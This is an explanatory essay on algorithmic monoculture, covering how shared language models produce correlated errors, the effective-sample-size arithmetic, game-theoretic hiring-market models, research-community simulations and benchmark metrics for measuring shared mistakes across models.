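# Algorithmic monoculture: how shared language models make answers alike and research findings fragile

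## What algorithmic monoculture is and why shared errors matter

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers or researchers rely on one algorithm, or on algorithms so alike that they make the same mistakes. In a polyculture, they rely on different algorithms or on human judgments whose errors are at least partly independent. Employers who buy the same résumé-screening software form a monoculture, as do lenders who all consult one credit score. The idea now applies much more widely because huge numbers of people ask a few language models questions of every kind.

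The problem is hard for any single user to see, because an algorithm that errs in one case out of ten errs at that rate whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. Wider use changes how the errors are distributed. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all ten will wrongly reject the same applicant in one case out of ten billion, but if they all follow the same algorithm, this will happen in one case out of ten. In research, twenty studies with the same hidden flaw can confirm one another and all be wrong.

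### From cornfields to language models

In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop species in a field at a time, which is efficient until a disease arrives to which the crop is susceptible. American corn breeders came to favor plants with Texas male sterile cytoplasm, because plants with this trait cannot pollinate themselves and so nobody has to remove their tassels. In 1970 a new race of a fungus that had been a minor nuisance produced a toxin to which these plants in particular were susceptible. It destroyed more than 15 percent of the corn crop, as Condon, Leng and colleagues (2013) recount in *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. They describe a similar episode in the 1940s, when farmers had planted oats bred to resist one fungus and the gene responsible made the plants susceptible to another.

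Computer scientists took up the comparison with biology in the 1990s. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) pointed out that an attack that works on one computer will work on every machine with the same configuration. They acknowledged that uniformity makes software easier to move, debug and maintain, so they proposed varying only what users would never notice. They altered a compiler to add a random amount of padding to certain memory allocations, which disrupted a known attack on a Linux printing program with little loss of speed.

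Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, used the argument against Microsoft, whose Windows system then made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States. They distinguished redundancy from diversification. A spare machine protects against a random fault, but a thousand spares with the same weakness are no help against an attack that can reach them all. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, thought Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in this sense. He also granted that uniformity has a respectable defense, since identical machines make it possible to manage risk consistently.

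With screening algorithms, the concern extended from machines under attack to decisions about people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, defined algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and proved that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lower the average quality of hires even when no shock occurs. Other scholars worried more about the people being judged. Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* tells of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm. When the same people receive the same bad outcome from every decision-maker, the pattern is called outcome homogenization. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the metric for it to 2022 work that linked the pattern to models built from shared components.

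The farming analogy does not settle whether monoculture is harmful in a given market. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that when the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture leaves as many people without work as polyculture does and changes only who they are. The calculation above about ten employers assumes that each firm hires everyone its algorithm passes, so it is a poor fit for a market with a fixed number of jobs. It is better suited to cases where one favorable decision does not prevent another, as when several awards juries can all honor the same actor.

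The term is used more loosely for language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) applies it to many leading models together, because they give a narrow range of answers where people's preferences vary widely. In this sense, a monoculture no longer requires a single algorithm, and models trained by different companies can form one if they behave almost alike.

### Why one model gives many people similar answers

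A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers by predicting likely next words. It scores every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next, turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the text so far and on billions of numbers fixed during training. Two strangers who type the same question into the same model therefore get answers drawn from the same probabilities, whereas two people asked the same question would draw on different memories. Some products also feed in a user's earlier conversations, which may change the answer, but the fixed numbers are the same for every user.

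Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The software divides the model's score for each possible word by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent and "no" 20 percent at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at 0.5 and 67 to 33 at 2. At zero, the model always picks "yes." A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but "yes" remains more likely than "no" at every setting.

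Most models in public use have also gone through preference training. People, or other models, compare answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to give the preferred kind more often. If most raters prefer one kind of answer, the model can end up giving it nearly always, even to the minority who would have chosen differently. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that developers' usual ways of collecting these comparisons miss much of the variety in what people want.

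A persona prompt tells a model which person to answer as, such as a retired nurse in Ohio. Researchers use these prompts to build silicon samples, which are sets of survey answers that a model gives as various people. The prompt changes the text but not the model's fixed numbers. If the model represents retired nurses inaccurately, every simulated nurse shares the error, and asking a thousand of them only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer.

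### One word for several kinds of sameness

Writers use "homogeneity" to mean at least three things. A single model may give much the same story each time someone asks for one. Different models may agree, so a user who asks a second company's model for another opinion gets the same one. And people may become more alike because they use models, as when students who draft with the same assistant hand in similar essays.

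Evidence for one of these kinds of sameness is weak evidence for the others. Raising the temperature can make a model repeat itself less while it agrees with other models as much as before. People edit suggestions and ignore some of them, so the variety of a model's output does not determine the variety of what its users produce. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes primary monoculture, the sameness that appears when nothing rewards agreement, from sameness that responds to a reward. In its coordination games, LLMs' choices were much more alike than people's even with no reward for matching. The models were also far better than people at converging on one action, and far worse at choosing different ones.

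Answers can be alike in opinion, error or style, and the distinction matters. Sameness of opinion concerns questions without a correct answer, so the natural standard is the spread of views among people. A model that always gives the majority's view on abortion misrepresents the population, even if it reports the majority's view accurately. Sameness of error can be identified only on questions with a correct answer. Agreement alone doesn't establish it, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on at least 80 percent of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers therefore need a null model, which assumes independence, to judge whether the observed agreement is excessive. Sameness of style covers wording, layout and habit, and it can spread while the underlying ideas stay as varied as before.

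Computer code is a clear example of that last possibility. Programmers often give a random-number generator a starting value, or seed, to make their results reproducible. Almost any number will do, and 42 is a common joking reference to a Douglas Adams novel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that the seed 42 became much more common with the use of AI coding assistants and that code style became more uniform, while approaches to the problems stayed as varied as before. Developers' work became more alike in the choices they left to the model, but not in those they made themselves. Someone measuring only surface similarity would have wrongly concluded that the developers' ideas had become less varied. This result comes from programming, though, and people doing other work will leave different choices to the model.

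### Monocultures of knowing and of knowers

The most widely used distinction between kinds of monoculture in science comes from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024). The paper describes one kind, a monoculture of knowing, as a narrowing of questions and methods. Researchers come to favor work that AI tools handle well, which tends to involve quantities and predictions, and overlook hypotheses that the tools cannot test. A similar narrowing happened without AI when social scientists moved their studies online. Questionnaires became more common and observations of behavior less common, because questionnaires are easy to put on a web page.

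A monoculture of knowers is a narrowing of standpoints, the perspectives that people's social positions give them when they ask questions and interpret evidence. It arises when a tool replaces many different people and everyone assumes the tool is neutral, even though it reflects the standpoint of its makers and training data. Messeri and Crockett compare this with the period when scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for objectivity. A silicon sample can produce both monocultures at once, because using one favors questions with countable answers and replaces many participants with one model.

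Their article is a conceptual argument and does not measure how far either process has gone. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) examines the monoculture of knowing in a simulation. Simulated research teams search for the best combination of yes-or-no decisions, such as which prediction method or animal model to use in developing a drug. The value of each decision depends on some of the others. A team can change decisions within its own specialty, copy a more successful neighbor, or ask an AI system that advises only on the computational decisions.

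In the simulation, giving every team the same advice helped the community only if the computational decisions were largely separable from the teams' other decisions and teams consulted the system in moderation. Otherwise, the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only under the same conditions. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped under a much wider range of conditions. The simulation shows that good advice can harm a community when every team gets the same advice, but finding out how often the harmful conditions occur in real research would require empirical study.

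### The arithmetic of shared errors

Statisticians have a simple way to express what shared errors cost. Take k estimates of the same quantity, each with error variance s², and let the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n independent estimates has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of estimates, also known as the effective sample size:

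n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0 the formula gives k, and with r = 1 it gives 1. Twenty studies with a correlation of 0.5 give 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. The last column below shows the upper limit, 1/r, which the result can't exceed however many estimates are added.

| Correlation r | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | 100 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
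| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would dismiss as small, removes two thirds of the value of twenty estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already calculated such limits for forecasts and expert judgments in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found the upper bounds "remarkably low."

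*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula, which Kohli credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine carried the information of about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators reached an effective number of 5.8 on the same data, so people share errors too, though much less. Some of the models' shared errors surely come from ambiguous sentences, but most of the shortfall in effective votes remained after Kohli allowed for the difficulty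 of the items.

Correlations near 0.5 do occur in practice. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average of 0.49 among 13 LLM judges on two datasets and 0.71 on another. But these are correlations between ratings, and competent judges' ratings will correlate simply because some answers are better than others. They should not be used in the formula, which requires correlations between errors. The formula also assumes that every pair of estimates is equally correlated. If that is doubtful, analysts can divide k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which grows as the estimates become more correlated. For Kohli's panel, this gave 2.16, almost the same as the formula's result.

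A bias common to all the studies is worse than a low effective number. Each study's result can be written as the true effect, plus a bias b from the shared model, plus the study's own noise. Averaging the results reduces the noise but not b. Suppose the true effect is zero, the bias is 0.2, and each study's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A typical 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.29 with twenty studies, and from about 0.16 to 0.24 with a hundred. Adding studies therefore narrows the interval around the wrong value.

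Those studies all contain the same error b, so their results differ only because of their separate noise. A reviewer who checks whether the results are consistent will find that they are and miss b. Detecting b requires comparing the studies with a result from human participants or from a model with different faults.

By the same arithmetic, using several models raises the effective number. Suppose the choice of model accounts for half the variance of a study's error, and factors specific to the study account for the other half. Twenty studies that use one model then have the correlation of 0.5 and the effective number of 1.9 given above. If the studies are divided equally among four models whose errors are independent, the effective number rises to 6.7. If the errors that the four models contribute are themselves correlated at 0.5, it rises only to about 3.

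## Mathematical models of many decision-makers sharing one algorithm

The effective-sample-size formula takes the correlation between errors as given. But people choose which algorithm to use, and their choices determine how correlated their errors are. Many also compete. For example, a candidate who joins one firm is no longer available to the next. Mathematical models of monoculture include both choice and competition, and are used to work out when sharing an algorithm leaves everyone worse off.

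### Two firms and one shared ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but hidden from them. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Every ranking is a random distortion of the true order, and a more accurate source distorts it less. The firms' private rankings are independent, but if both firms use the algorithm, they receive the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

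One of the theorem's two conditions is a "preference for the first position." When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. This condition makes a fresh opinion valuable. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate it with a hiring committee that has filled one of two posts and can either hire the runner-up or meet again the next day and rank everyone afresh. If the condition holds, the committee should meet again.

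The other condition, a "preference for weaker competition," is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

When both conditions hold, for any level of private accuracy there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both adopt it, they make worse hires in total than if both had kept their private rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

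In the proof, an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the private evaluators and gradually improves. At the start, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own private ranking, by the first condition. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some point in between, the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, it would do better than this if both firms used private rankings, so both would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at that point, the firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both firms are still worse off than if neither did.

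### A worked example with three candidates

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are ranked from best to worst in that order, and only A has value to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. A smaller q makes accurate rankings more likely. Let q be 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.45 for the shared one.

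| Ranking | Swapped pairs | Private (q = 0.5) | Shared (q = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 3.8% |

The shared ranking puts A first 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent for a private one. If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire the top two names on it. They miss A only when A comes last, so one of them hires A 87.7 percent of the time.

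With independent private rankings, the first firm hires A 57.1 percent of the time. It hires B 28.6 percent of the time, and the second firm then hires A if its own list puts A above C, which has a probability of 76.2 percent. The first firm hires C the remaining 14.3 percent of the time, and the second firm then hires A with a probability of 66.7 percent. In total, one of the two firms hires A 88.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than with the better algorithm. The difference arises when the first firm passes over A, because a second firm with its own list then hires A 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a second firm using the same list as the first.

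Neither firm can benefit from this by refusing the algorithm. The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring A, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Rival uses private ranking | Rival uses shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses private ranking | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses shared ranking | 46.5% | 43.9% |

The bottom row is higher in both columns, so each firm adopts the algorithm. Each then ends up with 43.9 percent, although each would have had 44.2 percent if neither had adopted it. The total is highest when exactly one firm uses the algorithm. The two then hire A 89.5 percent of the time, because one firm's opinion is better and the two opinions are still independent.

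With these private rankings, the trap exists only if the shared ranking puts A first between about 59.2 and 61.7 percent of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate than that, a firm whose rival has adopted it prefers not to use it. If it is more accurate, two firms that share it do better than two with private rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, sharing an algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Losses can be larger when a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. They could then construct cases in which the total value is positive under the best arrangement but negative under the shared algorithm.

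The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, a ranker fills each place in turn, with probabilities that depend only on the values of the remaining candidates. The second candidate on a shared list is then as good, on average, as the highest-ranked remaining candidate on an independent list, so sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than the normal distribution does, a firm can do better with its rival's list than with an independent list of equal accuracy.

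### Many firms and the tail of the noise

The gap between monoculture and polyculture can be much larger when there are many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modeled a market with more applicants than places. Each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, while applicants' preferences among firms vary at random. Firms see each applicant's value plus noise, which is shared by all firms under monoculture and drawn separately for each firm under polyculture.

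Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their current match. In their model, this means that all firms set the same cutoff and make offers to everyone who scores above it, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant gets a job under monoculture if the one shared score clears the cutoff, and under polyculture if the highest score from any firm does. The cutoff is higher under polyculture because everyone has more chances to score well but the number of jobs is the same.

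Judging applicants by their highest score works very well when there are enough firms and extreme errors are rare. Suppose one applicant is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, and the noise in each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With one score each, the weaker applicant comes out ahead about 40 percent of the time. With 25 scores each, the weaker applicant has the highest score only about 3 percent of the time. By then, both applicants have almost certainly received a score close to the highest possible for them, so their luck cancels out and the difference in value remains.

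Peng and Garg proved that firms that each evaluate applicants themselves (polyculture) come to hire only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. Firms that share one algorithm (monoculture) make the same errors however many firms there are. With enough firms, polyculture therefore leads to better hires even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any firm's own evaluation.

The proof requires noise with a tail lighter than exponential, meaning that the probability of an error falls faster than exponentially as the error gets larger. The normal distribution meets this condition, although convergence is slower than in the example above. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) showed that long-tailed noise has the opposite effect, making admission completely random with respect to merit when many colleges judge independently. Each successful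 student is admitted because some college greatly overrates them, and such an error is as likely to favor a weak student as a strong one. A single shared score would do better in that market because it gives stronger students better odds. Whether polyculture selects better than a shared score therefore depends on how often evaluators make very large errors, which has to be measured for each kind of decision.

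Applicants' interests differ from those of firms. In the 2023 model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets it at their favorite firm, because a score that meets one firm's cutoff meets every firm's. Under polyculture, many successful applicants get a lower choice. For strong applicants, monoculture increases both the chance of getting their favorite job and the risk of getting none.

Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely. Under polyculture, each extra application gives an applicant another chance at a lucky score, which favors people who can afford the fees. Peng and Garg cite data from the Common Application, a shared form for American colleges, showing that students who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. In simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, these differences between monoculture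 and polyculture persisted when applicants largely agreed about which firms were best.

### Who is shut out, and how independent the alternative is

Raghavan, who had helped prove the two-firm theorem, and the philosopher Brian Hedden later argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They point out that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people unemployed either way. If 90 firms with one job each choose among 100 candidates, ten people go without a job. Under a shared algorithm, they are the ten it ranks lowest. Under polyculture, contrary to what one might assume, a person can miss out without being near the bottom of all 90 lists. Even someone whom every firm ranks second can end up jobless, if each firm has a different favorite. With three candidates, two firms and purely random rankings, a given candidate has a one in three chance of going without a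 job in both cases, since this happens in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones.

The same reasoning applies to social groups, but the result depends on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while a polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, a monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but a polyculture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. Critics such as the philosopher Kathleen Creel are more concerned with the earlier stage, when software decides whose résumé a person will read. A polyculture lets more people through that stage. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is worth little to people who still don't get a job, though they grant that an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

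They also object that both models compare monoculture with an unrealistically good alternative. Private evaluators in the models make independent errors, but real hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Language models from different companies also share many errors.

Suppose the two private evaluators in the three-candidate example sometimes produce the same list because they share habits, and otherwise produce independent lists. Their advantage over the shared algorithm disappears once they coincide about a quarter of the time. An argument for polyculture therefore needs evidence that the alternatives really differ, as well as evidence that the shared algorithm errs.

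### How large the loss can be when firms choose freely

Peng and Garg compare a market in which everyone uses the shared score with one in which nobody does. If firms can choose, they will abandon a shared algorithm when a private one serves them better, which limits the damage. Computer scientists measure this damage by the price of anarchy, which is the highest total payoff that any combination of choices could achieve divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

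Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that this ratio is at most 2 in a generalized version of the two-firm model, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who coauthored the two-firm model.) In the three-candidate example, the best total is 89.5 percent and the equilibrium total is 87.7 percent, so the ratio is only 1.02.

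The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, firm by firm. At equilibrium, some of the people hired in the best arrangement would already have gone to a firm that chose earlier. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium also achieves at least half, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who would still be available when their firm's turn came. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as it would by hiring that person. No firm gains by switching at equilibrium, so the firms together must already get at least half of the best total.

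The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that no hire can have negative value, which rules out the cases in which Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the total could change sign. The second is that the rankings are "stochastically consistent," meaning that for any two candidates, with everyone else's position held fixed, the correct order is at least as likely as the wrong one. Without the second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For milder bias, where the correct order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, Kleinberg and colleagues give a bound of 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². If δ is 0.2, the bound rises from 2 to about 2.6.

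Hedden and Raghavan conclude from the bound that monoculture can do only modest harm when firms choose rationally. That reading is generous, since a ratio of 2 means losing half of the achievable value. But the case that comes close to 2 is quite artificial, with many firms and an enormous pool of candidates, only two of whom are worth hiring. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first but places the other at random, while a second shared ranking reliably puts both near the top. The firms all choose the first ranking when they should all choose the second. The loss in this case comes from which ranking they share, not from sharing one, since the best arrangement is also a monoculture.

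The bound does not hold for every kind of sharing. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) modeled writers who choose how far to adopt the style of a shared language model. In their model, a writer's distinctive style also benefits other people, but writers consider only their own benefit and so may conform too much. The ratio between the best outcome and the one writers choose has no fixed upper limit.

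### One algorithm that averages many

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture can contain a polyculture. If many firms' scores are informative when combined, a single algorithm could collect them, average them and give every firm the result. They call this an ensemble monoculture.

Hedden and Raghavan tested the idea on 1,000 simulated candidates whose values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.5. In an ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same noisy score for each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm saw its own. In the ensemble monoculture, all firms saw the average of the polyculture's scores. The firms hired either one at a time or all at once, and each setup was repeated 1,000 times with varying numbers of firms. Firms in the ensemble monoculture always hired the best people, those in the polyculture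 came close behind, and those in the ordinary monoculture were somewhat further back.

The ensemble outperforms the polyculture because every hiring decision uses all the firms' information, whereas each firm in a polyculture uses only its own. With ten firms, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to about 0.16. That figure assumes the firms' errors are independent, an assumption Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible when others make it. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the noise only to about 0.37. Correlated errors weaken both the ensemble and the polyculture, and the simulation does not show how the two would then compare.

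Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble. One firm may use a personality test and another may look at candidates' social media, and a central vendor might not find it worthwhile to collect both. To include hiring managers' judgment, the vendor would have to ask each manager about every candidate, defeating the purpose of automation. They again point to competition as the answer, because a firm that gathers information the shared algorithm lacks can hire good people whom its rivals overlook. This works only if gathering the information costs less than the better hires are worth.

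### What nobody tries

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about learning over time. An algorithm that always recommends what looks best may never correct a mistaken early rejection. They study this with a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds and sees only what the chosen machine pays. A player who always picks the machine with the best record so far can abandon the better one forever after a few unlucky results.

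In Hedden and Raghavan's version, people arrive one after another and choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a small initial sample that everyone sees. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, in the long run, an observer with everyone's data would fail to identify the better option more often under monoculture than under polyculture.

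Having several groups helps the observer because any one group may settle permanently on the worse option, but the observer is misled only if every group does. If each group has a 10 percent chance of settling on the worse option, given the common sample, the chance that three groups all do so is 0.1 percent. If at least one group settles on each option, the observer eventually has plenty of data on both. But a group that has settled on the worse option keeps choosing it unless somebody pools the results and tells its members.

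In hiring, firms have to try more people because they cannot all employ the same favorite. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Firms still hired better performers under polyculture than under ordinary monoculture, and an observer could better identify the best candidates afterward. Performance was highest in a monoculture that began with all the firms' information pooled, and there the observer could identify the best candidates about as well as under polyculture.

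Real platforms such as Google and Netflix experiment more than the simulated ones. They deliberately show some results that they expect to be worse, to learn about them. A few users who ignore recommendations or have unusual tastes can also supply the missing information. The worry is therefore strongest where a shared system does not experiment and nearly everyone follows it.

### Research communities with a shared adviser

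Scientific research resembles the slot machines more than the job market, because one team's use of a method does not prevent another team from using it. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues described earlier uses an NK landscape, a model from evolutionary biology. N is the number of yes-or-no decisions in a research strategy, and K is the number of other decisions that affect the value of each one.

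If K is 0, a team that improves each decision separately will reach the best strategy. If K is large, the team can get stuck on a strategy that no single change improves, although a very different one would be better. Variety among teams helps because they get stuck on different strategies and can then learn from the team that did best.

O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues published an early version of *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* in 2025. In their simulation, 100 researchers faced 20 decisions, each of which depended on five others. An AI system advised on only four of the 20. The uniform AI passed on the settings that a top-performing researcher used for those four, and the personalized AI worked out the best settings for the researcher who asked.

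When researchers consulted the uniform system in place of colleagues, they did well at first and then converged on a mediocre solution. When they consulted it in place of running their own experiments, their community always did worse than all the others, including the one without AI. Personalized advice worked best when researchers asked for it infrequently. When they used it heavily in place of colleagues, the most successful community was one where only half the members had access. As with the two firms, having some members keep a different source of judgment helped.

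These results partly reflect how the AI system's four decisions were connected to the rest of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues chose at random which decisions depended on which, so on average fewer than one of the five influences on each of those four decisions came from the other three. As a result, settings that worked for one researcher often failed for another.

In the 2026 simulation, Fazelpour and colleagues varied how separable the AI system's decisions were from the rest. There were again 100 teams and 20 decisions, but the AI system now advised on ten of them. When a team asked for advice, the system gave it the settings used by the best-performing team. The researchers measured separability as the share of dependencies that stayed within the AI system's ten decisions or within the other ten, counting each decision's dependence on itself. When that share was at least 80 percent,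 light or moderate use of the system improved the community's final results. At 70 percent or less, light or moderate use helped little if at all, and heavy use did harm.

Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety by the number of decisions on which two teams differed, added up over the whole search. Uniform advice reduced variety by 25 percent on average. The reduction was largest for separable problems, where the advice helped most, so a loss of variety does not by itself show that a community is worse off. Besides settling too early, teams spent time asking for advice that did not suit their other decisions when they could have been experimenting.

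Uniform advice was riskiest for the most capable communities. It left a small lasting benefit when each team could experiment with only five decisions on its own, but the early gains often turned into losses when each could experiment with 15. Tailored advice helped more widely, but it came from a simulated system that knew every detail of a team's work and perfectly predicted the effect of each change. This advice was more useful when teams focused their own experiments on decisions the system could not advise on.

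In both simulations, a team can tell at once whether a suggestion improves its work, and it rejects any that does not. Bad advice therefore wastes only the time spent asking for it. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do far more harm in practice, because researchers often ask AI for help in areas where they cannot judge the answer. The simulated teams can settle for an inferior method, but they can never all believe the same false result.

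## Benchmark tests of whether different models make the same mistakes

The case for polyculture depends on having alternatives whose errors are at least partly independent. Researchers can use benchmarks to check whether language models from different companies meet this condition. In a benchmark, every model answers the same questions, and the correct answers are known. Leaderboards often publish each model's answer to each question, so researchers can compare the mistakes of hundreds of models without running any of them.

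### How to measure shared error

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions, each alone is right on another 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10, choosing the same wrong option on 6 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models choose the same option. Here it is 76 percent. Accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are unrelated, so the baseline for comparison is the roughly 65 percent agreement expected if their mistakes were independent.

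Another approach is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong:

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions that both get wrong

If a question has K options, two models that guess at random among the wrong ones will match with probability 1/(K − 1). The chance level for a whole benchmark is the average of this probability over its questions. In the example, the chance level is one third, and the two models match 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. This measure does not show how often both models get the same question wrong.

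When a task asks for a rating instead of a choice, researchers subtract a human rating from each model's rating of the same item and correlate the models' differences, called residuals, across items. The same method works for right-or-wrong questions if researchers score each answer 1 if right or 0 if wrong and subtract the model's accuracy from that score. The two models' residuals have a correlation of 0.375.

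Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, sets observed agreement against the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Observed agreement here means the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, so two models that choose different wrong options still count as agreeing. To correct this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*) kept the formula but redefined both of its parts. They call the new measure CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement).

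CAPA uses the probability that a model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. For each question, the analyst multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, the expected agreement is:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(K − 1)

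The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option. An analyst who knows only which options the models chose can give each chosen option a probability of 1. In the example, the expected agreement is 0.653 and the observed agreement is 0.76, so CAPA is 0.31.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it doesn't treat a model that slightly favors "yes" as the opposite of one that slightly favors "no." But this also means that two identical models that give even odds on every yes-or-no question get a CAPA of 0, just as independent models do. The score can therefore rise because models have become more confident, even if they are no more alike.

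Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured outcome homogenization with a ratio that works for any number of systems. If f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of k systems, the ratio is:

share of people whom all k systems fail / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

The ratio would be 1 if the systems failed independently. A "failure" can be a rejection, so the ratio can be calculated without a correct answer to compare against. Ratios from different settings are hard to compare because the maximum depends heavily on the failure rates and the number of systems. The ratio can't exceed 2 for two systems that each fail half of all people, but it reaches a billion for ten identical systems that each fail one person in ten.

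| Measure | Value under independence | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65% | 76% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 60% |
| Correlation of residuals | 0 | 0.375 |
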